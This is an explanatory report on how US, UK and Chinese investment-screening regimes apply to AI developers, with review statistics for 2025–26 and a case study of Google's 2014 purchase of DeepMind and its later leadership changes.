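# Investment screening and where frontier AI capability concentrates

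## How governments review foreign investment in AI companies

Investment screening is government review of an investment or takeover for risks to national security. The government can approve a deal, attach conditions to it or block it, and can usually undo a completed deal. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts these reviews. The United Kingdom reviews deals under its National Security and Investment Act 2021 (the NSI Act), and China does so through an office in its economic planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). All three governments now treat artificial intelligence as a sensitive sector.

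Investment screening laws apply to ownership, but governments worry about AI capability: the people who know how to train the most advanced models, the models themselves, and the computing power that runs them. A sale of shares does not by itself move any of these. Staff may stay where they are after a company is sold, or move abroad even though its owner hasn't changed. It is therefore an open question whether governments can determine where AI capability is located by controlling ownership, and the answer depends partly on what one counts as capability.

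### Three kinds of concentration

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the most capable AI models to a small number of firms in the United States and China, and puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind such systems at about 90 per cent. That share measures concentration by country, but concentration can also be measured by company or by owner, and the three measures can change independently.

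Suppose the world has five frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Four are in country A, one is in country B, and each has a different owner. A fund from country C, which has no AI industry of its own, then buys two of the developers in A and leaves their staff, models and data centres where they are. The number of companies and their locations stay the same, but there are now four owners, and the fund controls two developers. If instead the developer in B had moved its laboratory to A under the same shareholders, all frontier work would be in one country, with no change in the number of companies or owners.

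Investment screening clearly covers the fund's purchase but may not cover the laboratory's move, even though the move shifts far more capability across a border.

### CFIUS: control, and some stakes short of it

The Treasury chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which has nine member departments and offices. CFIUS can act only when the buyers include a foreign person. It therefore does not review an American-owned company's purchase of another American company, no matter how much AI capability the merger concentrates in one company.

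CFIUS's oldest power is to review deals that could give a foreign investor control of an American company. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines control to include direct or indirect power over a company, "whether or not exercised", including power that comes from a dominant minority of the votes. *§ 800.301*, the rule on control deals as reprinted by CustomsMobile, gives the example of a foreign company that buys half the voting shares of an American company and promises not to use its votes for ten years. CFIUS can still review that deal. It can also review an early investment in a start-up if the start-up is already hiring and planning and the investment could give the investor control.

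In 2018 Congress extended CFIUS's jurisdiction to some stakes that fall short of control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). The target must be a "TID US business", one that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also gain at least one of the rights listed in the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces: access to important non-public technical information, a place on the board as member or observer (or the right to nominate someone), or a part in substantive decisions beyond voting its shares. There is no minimum percentage, and an example in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* treats a 4 per cent stake with the right to observe board meetings as a covered investment. A stake that carries none of these rights and does not amount to control is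 outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. Another eCFR example applies this to a foreign investor in a fund who sits on the fund's advisory board but gets no technical information, board rights or say in the company that the fund has bought into.

CFIUS can review a purchase of assets only if the assets together make up a business. In the examples that CustomsMobile reprints, a foreign company that buys only a piece of proprietary software has not bought a business, but one that also buys the customer lists, branding and domain names has. By the same reasoning, a foreign buyer of only a copy of an AI model might escape review, while one that also took on the team and the customers would not. CFIUS also cannot review a new venture in which a foreign company sets up its own American subsidiary, hires people and buys the technology it needs, because the company has not acquired an existing business.

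Most filing is voluntary, but the parties must file at least 30 days before completion in two situations. The first is when a foreign government holds a substantial interest in an investor that is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID business. The second is when the business makes or develops a critical technology that it would need American permission to export to the investor.

According to its website, CFIUS accepts either a short declaration, which gets a 30-day assessment, or a full notice. The review of a notice starts only when Treasury staff judge the filing complete, and it lasts up to 45 days. During the review, the parties normally have three business days to answer each request for information. If a risk remains, CFIUS can investigate for another 45 days, and for 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. These limits add up to at most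 120 days, but parties can withdraw a filing with the committee's consent and resubmit it.

CFIUS can clear a deal, agree or impose conditions (known as mitigation), or send the case to the president, who alone can prohibit the deal. To do so, the president must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act to impair national security and that no other law deals adequately with the danger. Presidents have prohibited deals 11 times, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Clearance protects the parties from a second review in most circumstances, a protection known as a safe harbour. If the parties never file, the government can review the deal at any later date and force the investor to sell. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential and will neither confirm nor deny that it has received a filing, so outsiders often cannot tell whether it reviewed a particular stake in an AI developer.

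### Whether frontier models are "critical technologies"

A developer's exposure to CFIUS depends partly on whether its technology meets the legal definition of "critical technologies". CFIUS names AI as a priority among critical technologies, but the definition, in eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies*, has no entry for AI. A model counts only if export control law already covers it. The definition refers to other lists: weapons on the US Munitions List, certain items on the Commerce Control List (the main register of civilian and dual-use goods and technologies under export control), nuclear equipment and materials, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that the Commerce Department controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

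For a time, the Commerce Control List included one class of AI model. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added entry 4E091 for model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the entry as covering closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the entry stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026. On that date *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)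 lists 4E091 among the provisions removed.

Section 1758 may also have briefly made two AI models critical technologies for CFIUS. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and required a licence before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies and a separate rule about military-intelligence users abroad. The interim power is part of section 1758. Linklaters' *"Emerging and Foundational Technologies" Update* explains that earlier Commerce export controls on other technologies made them critical technologies for CFIUS. If a letter to a single company has the same effect, which is an inference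 from the wording of the rules, Mythos and Fable were critical technologies for 18 days. Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The practical effect is small because the regulations fix a technology's status for filing purposes at an early point in a deal, such as the signing of a binding agreement. Only parties who reached that point within those 18 days could have had a duty to file.

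As of December 2026, neither frontier models nor their weights are critical technologies in their own right. CFIUS can still review any foreign takeover of a frontier developer, because control cases don't require a critical technology. It can review a minority stake only if it shows that the developer is a TID business on some other ground, such as holding sensitive personal data about its users or working with another controlled technology. That may often be easy. Commerce could also change the status of models and weights within a day by issuing another letter.

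### The NSI Act: domestic buyers and intellectual property

The British law came into force on 4 January 2022. A unit in the Cabinet Office runs the reviews, and a minister, the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, makes the decisions. The Act applies to all buyers on the same terms, whatever their nationality, so it covers a British company that buys a British AI developer. According to the UK government's *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, it also covers reorganisations within a corporate group where the ultimate owner stays the same.

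For companies, the Act applies when an investor's holding of shares or votes rises above 25 or 50 per cent, or reaches 75 per cent. It therefore covers an increase from 20 to 30 per cent or from 40 to 55 per cent, but usually not one from 30 to 40 per cent. The Act also applies, whatever the percentage, when an investor gains votes that let it pass or block resolutions, or gains "material influence" over the company's policy, a test that the government takes from competition law. A 20 per cent shareholder might have material influence if it is the largest shareholder and has standing in the industry.

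The Act goes further than CFIUS on assets. It covers land, movable property and intellectual property, which the UK government defines as ideas, information or techniques with economic value. The government can review an acquisition if the buyer gains the ability to use such an asset, or to use it more than before, even if only through a contract that grants rights of use. Model weights seem to fit that definition easily, which matters for deals that combine a licence with hiring staff. The Act also covers foreign companies that carry on activities in the United Kingdom or supply goods or services to people there, as most large AI developers do.

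Buyers must notify the government before acquiring a company active in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. This requirement does not cover asset purchases. A notifiable deal completed without approval is legally void, and the buyer may face civil or criminal penalties. Outside those areas, notification is voluntary, but the government can "call in" a deal for review when it reasonably suspects a risk to national security.

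Once the UK government accepts a notification, it has 30 working days to decide whether to call the deal in. A full assessment takes up to 30 more working days, and the minister can extend it by another 45. The minister then clears the deal, imposes conditions on it, blocks it or unwinds it. If a completed deal did not require notification, the government can call it in within six months of learning of it, and no later than five years after completion. The United States has no equivalent time limit for deals that were not filed.

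### China's 2021 Measures: substance over the place of registration

China's Foreign Investment Security Review Measures took effect in 2021. The NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce jointly lead the system, and the office that handles cases is within the NDRC. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a Beijing lawyer's account of the regime, describes the Measures as covering new ventures, such as a new laboratory built in China by a foreign company, as well as purchases of shares or assets. In this respect, their scope is wider than that of either Western law.

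Foreign investors must file before making any investment in military or defence-related sectors, or near military sites. In a longer list of important sectors, which includes information technology, internet services and "key technologies", they must file only if they would gain actual control. An investor has control if it holds more than half the equity, has enough votes to materially influence shareholder or board decisions, or can materially influence the company's business decisions, personnel, finances or technology in any other way. A foreign partner with a small stake but strong influence over the engineering team could meet that last test.

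China's review has three stages, of 15, 30 and 60 business days. The total of 105 matches Britain's, though the Chinese office can extend the last stage in special circumstances. The office can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. After a prohibition, the authorities can order the parties to sell the shares or assets and undo the deal's effects. Parties that fail to file or comply risk penalties, including marks against their credit record.

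Zhou stresses that Chinese officials look at where a company's technology, staff and data came from and give little weight to where its holding company is registered. The main example is the NDRC's April 2026 order against Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. CFIUS can review an investment only if it involves a business in the United States, and an American company's branch located wholly abroad does not count as one.

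The table below applies all three laws to the same deals to show how they differ. In each row, the developer is based in the country that runs the review.

| Deal | CFIUS | NSI Act | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign company buys the whole developer | Reviewable | Reviewable | Reviewable |
| A domestic company buys it | Outside | Reviewable | Outside |
| A foreign investor takes 4 per cent and a board observer's seat | Reviewable if the developer is a TID business | Only if this brings material influence | Duty to file only if this brings control, or in military sectors |
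| A foreign company buys a copy of the software and nothing else | Outside | Reviewable | Possibly, as a purchase of assets |
| A foreign company opens its own laboratory and hires local staff | Outside | Outside, unless it takes over an existing business or asset | Reviewable |

### Merger control and export control

Governments hold two other powers over the same companies that news reports often confuse with security review. One is merger control, under which a competition authority examines whether the combined firm could raise prices or shut out rivals, regardless of the owner's nationality. If two American-owned frontier developers merged, American officials could stop them on competition grounds but not through CFIUS. In the United States, the concentration of AI capability in a few companies is therefore mostly a matter for merger control.

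Export controls govern who may receive an item, so they can apply without an investment deal. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement that covered every foreign person in the world, including foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the original letter and had not needed to. CFIUS would have had to wait for a foreign investor to appear and then get nine agencies to agree on a position.

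The legal basis of that letter is open to doubt. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which Commerce said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and a customer of Anthropic has sued to have the directive set aside. Export controls on hardware have a firmer legal basis. The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule covers these transactions even though they involve no transfer of shares. China has its own controls on technology exports, and can use them to block a deal that has passed its security review.

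Outbound screening is a separate process in which a government limits what its own investors may put into foreign companies. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would put the American version on a new statutory basis.

### Four questions for every case

The outcome of a review is a poor guide to its effect. Staff can leave one by one after a government blocks a sale, or all stay where they are after it clears one. Four questions, which apply to every case, help distinguish these situations.

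Where an AI company's staff worked before and after a deal is the simplest evidence of where its know-how is located. Job locations are often public, and they are the closest thing to a direct measure.

Reviewers next consider who controls the models and the computing power. The shareholder, the holder of the model weights and the owner of the data centre may all be different parties. A developer that rents all its computing power from one foreign supplier depends on that supplier, regardless of who owns the developer's shares.

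The next step is to estimate what would probably have happened without the review. The buyer might have dropped the deal for commercial reasons, or the developer might have run out of money and closed. Nobody can observe this directly, so the estimate is always a judgement, and it is least reliable when the government has kept its reasons secret.

A foreign company that cannot buy an American AI developer can still open a laboratory nearby and offer the developer's researchers better pay. Under the CFIUS regulations, this does not count as an acquisition.

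## How often reviews stop or change a deal

Governments block very few of the deals they review. The US president prohibited two of the deals that companies filed with CFIUS in 2025, and British ministers blocked one in the year to March 2026. More deals collapsed during review or went ahead under conditions, but these were also a small share of the total in both countries.

### The United States in 2025

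According to its annual report for 2025, CFIUS handled 347 filings that year: 207 full notices and 140 short declarations. It opened an investigation into 114 of the notices and cleared 15 after the companies accepted conditions. Companies withdrew 61 notices. They refiled 51 of these, usually because they needed more time to consider CFIUS's proposed conditions, and abandoned the other 10 deals. Three of those deals ended for commercial reasons. In the other seven, CFIUS could find no conditions that would remove the security risk, or the companies refused the conditions it proposed.

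Including the two presidential prohibitions, security concerns ended nine deals, or 2.6 per cent of filings. The true share of deals is somewhat higher because the total counts some deals more than once, for example when companies withdraw a notice and refile it. *CFIUS at 50* (2026), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, estimates that the 207 notices represent about 170 separate deals. Adding the declarations that did not lead CFIUS to ask for a full notice gives roughly 275 deals. On that basis, security concerns stopped about 3.3 per cent of deals, and CFIUS cleared another 5.5 per cent with conditions.

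Companies abandoned 14 deals in 2023, seven in 2024 and 10 in 2025, but these counts are too small to show much of a trend. Only nine of the 2,263 notices that companies filed over the ten years from 2016 led to a presidential decision, and none of those nine were filed in 2021, 2022 or 2023.

CFIUS does not name the two prohibited deals, but its grouping of cases by filing year suggests they are HieFo's purchase of assets from Emcore and Suirui's purchase of Jupiter Systems. HieFo, a Chinese-controlled company, bought semiconductor production assets from Emcore, a New Jersey company, in 2024. In January 2026, President Trump ordered it to give them up. Suirui International bought Jupiter Systems in 2020, and in 2025 Trump ordered it to sell the company. Suirui did not comply, so the Justice Department sued. A federal court has since rejected a constitutional challenge by Suirui's parent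 company and issued a preliminary injunction to move the sale forward.

Listing the orders by date would instead pair Suirui with Nippon Steel. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in 2025, but the deal went ahead under a security agreement after CFIUS reviewed it again under President Trump.

HieFo had owned its assets for at least a year before the order, and Suirui had owned Jupiter for about five. An order to sell can return shares and equipment to American owners, but it can't erase what the buyer's engineers have learned. The same problem arises with any completed deal that CFIUS discovers late. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible unfiled deals, looked closely at 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine.

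The CFIUS figures do not show what share of reviewed deals involved AI. CFIUS reviewed 166 transactions involving American critical technology companies. Japanese acquirers accounted for the most, with 20, followed by French acquirers with 16 and Israeli acquirers with 15. Chinese acquirers accounted for eight. The total is not a count of AI deals, because frontier models are not critical technologies in their own right. CFIUS also sorts companies by standard industry codes, which could place an AI developer under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research, alongside companies that do no AI work.

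### What the conditions require

Conditions can affect the location of AI capability more directly than a prohibition. CFIUS's examples from 2025 include:

- limits on sharing intellectual property and technical information;
- controls on who may enter certain facilities or use certain systems;
- requirements to keep facilities, equipment and operations in the United States;
- bans on certain categories of staff holding certain positions.

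Such terms could keep an AI developer's model weights and data centres in the country even under a foreign owner, but they would not stop a researcher from resigning and taking a job abroad.

CFIUS can also let a foreign investor keep its financial interest in a company without a say in how the company is run. The committee's 2025 report mentions proxy agreements, under which someone acceptable to the government exercises the investor's governance rights. Kirkland & Ellis note that earlier annual reports did not name this tool.

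Officials have to check that companies keep to these terms, often for years. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. It made 40 site visits during the year, down from 79 in 2024. Kirkland & Ellis attributes the fall mainly to gaps in government funding. CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025. It does not publish the terms of individual agreements, so outsiders cannot judge how many of the 15 conditional clearances made much difference in practice.

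Britain imposes similar conditions. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Business as usual*, recent orders have required companies to maintain capabilities in the United Kingdom, change their governance or protect their data. In a case involving a fire safety device, the government restricted work on internet-connected devices with partners incorporated outside approved jurisdictions.

### The United Kingdom, April 2025 to March 2026

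The British government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, about 16 per cent more than the year before, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). It called in 60 deals for full assessment, including six that nobody had notified. It issued nine binding final orders, of which eight allowed the deal to go ahead with conditions and one blocked it. Companies withdrew from another four deals after a call-in.

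Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) reports that the government cleared 40 called-in deals without conditions. The outcomes do not add up to 60 because some decisions concerned deals called in during the previous year, and some reviews were still open in March.

The blocked deal was a joint venture between Versarien, a British company, and Anhui Boundary Innovative Materials Technology, a Chinese one. It concerned graphene, a form of carbon with both civilian and military uses. The government was worried about the security of know-how and intellectual property, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026). Ministers used an investment law to stop knowledge from leaving the country.

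After March 2026, the UK government also blocked the sale of a communications company that supplies the emergency services, according to Freshfields' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026). Freshfields count eight deals blocked or unwound since the Act came into force, all involving buyers associated with China or Russia. The government has reviewed more than 3,900 deals in that time, so it has blocked or unwound about one in 500 by order.

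The table compares the two countries. It counts all four British withdrawals as stopped deals, although some may have ended for commercial reasons.

| | United States, 2025 | United Kingdom, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings or deals reviewed | 347 | 1,226, including six that nobody notified |
| In-depth reviews opened | 114 | 60 |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 | 8 |
| Abandoned or withdrawn | 7 over security, 3 for commercial reasons | 4, reasons not published |
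| Blocked | 2 | 1 |
| Share blocked | 0.6 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
| Share stopped in any way over security | 2.6 per cent | At most 0.4 per cent |

The American rate is at least six times the British one, but this does not mean that CFIUS is stricter. British filings are mostly compulsory and include many low-risk deals by domestic buyers, which CFIUS does not review. Buyers with links to the United Kingdom took part in 72 per cent of accepted British notifications.

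The British figures differ greatly by the buyer's country. Buyers with links to China accounted for 2 per cent of accepted notifications, or about 25 deals, but for 30 per cent of call-ins, or 18 deals. They also received three of the nine final orders. Even so, most Chinese deals that reach a full assessment seem to pass it. About 14 of the 44 cases the government closed without an order involved Chinese buyers.

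### AI in the British figures

Unlike CFIUS, the British government publishes figures for AI as a separate sector. AI accounted for 7 per cent of call-ins in 2025-26, down from 21 per cent in 2024-25 and 15 per cent in 2023-24, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom government publishes the fifth annual report* (2026). That works out at about four deals, compared with 12 in 2024-25 and six in 2023-24. None of the nine final orders involved the AI sector. AI also fell from fourth to sixth place among the sectors companies cited most often in notifications, even though investment in AI was growing quickly.

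Over the same period, data infrastructure's share of call-ins rose from 11 to 30 per cent, and the sector accounted for three of the nine final orders. Baker McKenzie suggest that the government's focus on data centres may explain the rise.

The government plans to narrow the definition of AI that makes notification compulsory. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a new definition that covers companies that create or modify AI systems and leaves out most companies that only use them. It would also leave out consumer AI and ordinary business use, according to Irwin Mitchell's *National Security and Investment Regime (NSI) Reforms*. The definition would therefore cover a laboratory that trains its own models but not a shop that uses an off-the-shelf chatbot. It is less clear whether it would cover a company that adapts another developer's model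 for its own customers, and the final wording of the rules will matter there.

The change would do little to reduce total filings, because the wider package of reforms also extends the rules on data centres and other sectors. The official estimate for the whole package ranges from 35 more notifications a year to 10 fewer (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The government published its plans on 12 March 2026, and the old rules stay in force until new regulations replace them.

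Frontier developers would still have to notify under the new definition, so a fall in the AI share of notifications after the change may only mean that companies using AI have stopped filing. The government also announced in July 2026 that the unit that runs the reviews would move from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime*.

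### Deals that never reach a review

Screening can also influence deals that officials never see, so low blocking rates do not prove that it has little effect. A Chinese fund that expects a refusal may not make an offer, and a start-up may turn down foreign money to avoid a long review. Companies can also change the terms before they file. A minority stake may fall outside CFIUS's jurisdiction if the foreign investor gives up its board seat and access to technical information. The published figures would include none of these changes.

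Suppose buyers in each of two countries are considering 100 risky deals. In the first country, the law deters nobody, so all 100 buyers file, and the government blocks two deals and clears the rest. In the second, the law deters 98 buyers, and the government blocks the remaining two deals. Both governments report two blocked deals, even though the second country's law prevented all 100.

Goodwin offered two explanations for the low British rate: buyers may have become reluctant to pursue risky deals, or the law may catch too many harmless ones. China's share of call-ins fell from 41 per cent in 2023-24 to 32 and then 30 per cent, which Baker McKenzie see as a possible sign of reluctance, but the number of Chinese cases held steady while the total grew. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) gives totals of 41 call-ins in 2023-24 and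 56 in 2024-25, and there were 60 in 2025-26, so China accounted for about 17, 18 and 18.

The American figures are no clearer. Critical technology filings with Chinese acquirers fell from 16 in 2024 to 8 in 2025, but Kirkland & Ellis describe the 2025 figure as in line with 2022 and 2023, which makes 2024 the unusual year. The counts also include refilings, so a few difficult deals could account for much of the difference.

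Reviews can also discourage investment by delaying it. In the United Kingdom, cases that ended in a final order took a median of 97 working days from the call-in. In the United States, the median case that went to investigation took 91 days, not counting days when gaps in government funding paused the review period. Those pauses added a total of more than 120 days to some cases. An AI start-up that needs money for computing power may prefer a domestic investor who can pay within weeks, even if CFIUS would eventually approve the foreign one.

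Measuring deterrence requires a comparison with what would have happened without the law. A 2018 reform extended CFIUS's reach to some minority stakes. Researchers can compare how Chinese investment changed after the reform in start-ups that it exposed to review and in similar start-ups that it did not. If investment fell much further in the exposed group, the reform is a likely cause. Investors from countries that worry CFIUS less can serve as a second comparison, since a general downturn in the sector would affect them too.

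Even a careful study of this kind would have weaknesses. China tightened limits on money leaving the country shortly before the reform, and its trade dispute with the United States began at about the same time. Some Chinese investors also put money into American companies through funds registered elsewhere, so the data may miss their investments. A fall in Chinese investment would not by itself show that AI capability had stayed in the United States. A start-up might replace a Chinese investor with an American one and keep the same staff, or fail to find a replacement and lose its engineers to a larger company.

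### No known blocked purchase of a frontier developer

No government is publicly known to have blocked the purchase of a frontier developer. American presidents have prohibited 11 deals and British ministers have blocked or unwound eight, but none was for a frontier developer. The closest case is China's order against Meta's purchase of Manus, which built AI agents largely on other companies' models. There could be cases that are not public, because CFIUS does not identify the deals that companies abandon during its reviews.

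Deterrence may be part of the reason, but there are simpler explanations. The world has only a handful of frontier developers, and the largest are now too expensive for almost any foreign buyer. Investors who want a share of their profits can buy a minority stake without the rights that would bring it under CFIUS review.

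## DeepMind, Arm and Graphcore: British companies sold to foreign buyers

Most foreign buyers cannot now afford a frontier AI developer, but Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for a few hundred million dollars in January 2014. DeepMind went on to lead the development of Google's Gemini models. Since at least 2018, British investors and politicians have asked whether the government should have stopped the sale. They ask the same about Arm, a Cambridge chip designer that the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought in 2016. SoftBank also bought a smaller British chip company, Graphcore, in 2024.

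All three companies kept their headquarters in Britain after they were sold to foreign buyers. DeepMind's day-to-day leadership also stayed in Britain for 12 years after its sale before moving abroad.

### The 2014 sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general-purpose learning systems. Google confirmed the purchase on 27 January 2014, when DeepMind still had a one-page website, but did not disclose the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of $400 million to $500 million, while City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* puts the price at £400 million, then about $660 million.

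Facebook also wanted to buy DeepMind. Analysts told the Financial Times that Google had offered better terms, according to *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), a notice from USI, the Swiss university where Legg took his doctorate. Both bidders were American, which matters for any argument about a veto.

No competition authority in Britain, the European Union or the United States examined the deal. British merger control applied at the time if the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or if the merged companies would supply at least a quarter of some market. DeepMind had very little revenue and hardly anything on sale, so the deal met neither test. Ministers could intervene on national security grounds, but in most cases only if a deal met one of those tests. CFIUS had no role because the buyer was American and the target was not.

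British politicians also paid the sale little attention. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, found no formal government statement on it and only one mention of DeepMind in the 2014 parliamentary record, in a House of Lords debate on research spending in July. A stronger law might not have helped much then, since officials would first have had to recognise a small research company as strategically important. Today the NSI Act's duty to notify would at least alert them to such a deal.

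### The ethics board and the attempt at independence

The government placed no conditions on the sale, so the only limits on Google were those that DeepMind's founders had negotiated. They sold on the understanding that Google would keep their technology out of military use and set up a board to oversee ethics and safety. Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, according to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. Google created a board, but neither company would say who sat on it. In 2017 DeepMind opened its own ethics research unit, which could study and advise but not overrule Google.

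DeepMind's leaders then spent several years asking Google for a separate legal structure, so that no single corporation would control the most advanced systems they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in 2021. DeepMind had little to bargain with, because almost all of its revenue came from Google, which paid it for internal services at rates Google set. Google had also waived about $1.5 billion of DeepMind's debts.

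*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the promise about military use eroded in stages. In 2018 Google publicly committed not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that language in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed that the Pentagon could run Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google staff, including senior researchers at DeepMind, signed an open letter against the deal. A group of London staff began a union drive in May, and Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily.

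If the British government had made the same promises a condition of the sale, officials could have monitored compliance and punished a breach. The founders had become Google employees, so their main remedy for a breach was to resign.

### What moved and what stayed

When Google bought DeepMind, it gained legal control of the company's models. It also became DeepMind's source of computing power, which DeepMind had cited as a reason to sell. According to a 2014 City AM report, the laboratory stayed in London but answered from the start to Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, in California.

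Much of DeepMind's research stayed in London. In 2023, nine years after the sale, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2 per cent, and without DeepMind it would have been 1.9 per cent, according to Financial Times figures cited by the AI Now Institute. An American-owned company therefore accounted for almost three quarters of Britain's share. The measure is crude because it counts only published work and assigns all of DeepMind's papers to Britain, but it suggests that the takeover had not emptied the London laboratory.

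In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and made Hassabis head of the combined Google DeepMind, which gave London more authority. ThePrint's *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), a republished Bloomberg column, describes the sale as an American takeover that became a British one internally, because DeepMind came to control Google's other AI operations.

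That arrangement lasted until August 2026. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to staff from Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced on 5 August that Hassabis would give up day-to-day duties and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind since its early days but works in Mountain View, California, while Hassabis remains in London.

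Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power to California and reduced the laboratory's independence. Google disputed this, saying that much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its autonomy in research. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, reports that Hassabis was not forced out and cites two sources who described a gradual handover of the Gemini work to Kavukcuoglu. On either account, the person who runs Gemini development no longer works in Britain.

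It is harder to say how many researchers have moved, because neither Google's announcement nor Nolan's article gives staff numbers by city. Several prominent London researchers have left the company, among them John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who worked on the protein-structure system AlphaFold and went to Anthropic. *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes* (Koopman, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded in Britain, so some researchers who leave DeepMind may stay in London and work for another American company.

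DeepMind built up its technical safety research in London under Legg. In February 2024 Google DeepMind set up a wider safety and alignment organisation, which included an existing London team, under Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Safety researchers therefore remained in London, but London no longer had sole direction of their work. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the safety team, resigned in June 2026 and said the Pentagon deal had triggered his decision. That dispute was over a decision Google could make because it owned DeepMind, and it would have arisen wherever the team was based.

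### Would a veto have kept DeepMind at the frontier?

Ian Hogarth, a British investor who later chaired the government's AI taskforce, made the best-known case for a veto in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*. He argued that AI would become a strategic resource because it would affect every part of the economy, and that countries would compete for the researchers, computing power and data behind it. DeepMind was Britain's strongest asset in that competition. Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked DeepMind's sale to Google to keep the company independent, and whether it should buy the company back.

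Later events support part of his argument. AI did become a matter of state rivalry, and the changes of August 2026 showed that Google could move DeepMind's leadership without asking anyone in Britain. Britain also lost economically, according to the Bloomberg column. Alphabet's market value has risen by about $4 trillion since 2014. If DeepMind accounted for only 1 per cent of Alphabet's current value, it would rank in the top quarter of the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London.

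If ministers had blocked only Google, DeepMind could have turned to Facebook, with much the same result. To keep DeepMind British-owned, ministers would have had to refuse every large foreign buyer, and DeepMind would then have needed another way to pay for its research.

British investors were unlikely to provide the money. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that venture capital hardly existed in London when Hassabis sought funding for an earlier company there in the 1990s. One supposed venture capitalist took him to lunch and offered him a job as a currency trader. Conditions had improved by 2014, but DeepMind's early backers still included American investors such as Peter Thiel. Public computing power was also scarce. Britain had 1.4 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2023 and ranked tenth, behind Italy, Russia and Finland, according to the AI Now Institute.

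Hassabis understood the funding problem when he sold DeepMind, according to Mallaby's account in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). The sale gave DeepMind a parent company with a large, steady income, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. The Bloomberg columnist, who regrets the sale, concedes that an independent DeepMind might have struggled to sustain its research culture for so long. The $1.5 billion in debt that Google waived indicates roughly how much money DeepMind would have needed from someone else.

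OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier without selling themselves outright. They raised very large investments from American cloud companies, OpenAI from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. An independent DeepMind might have struck a similar deal once such money became available, from about 2019, keeping its own board and a British headquarters but running its models on an American company's computers. It would first have had to survive five more years of costly research with almost no product to sell, while Google and Facebook were free to open laboratories in London and hire its staff.

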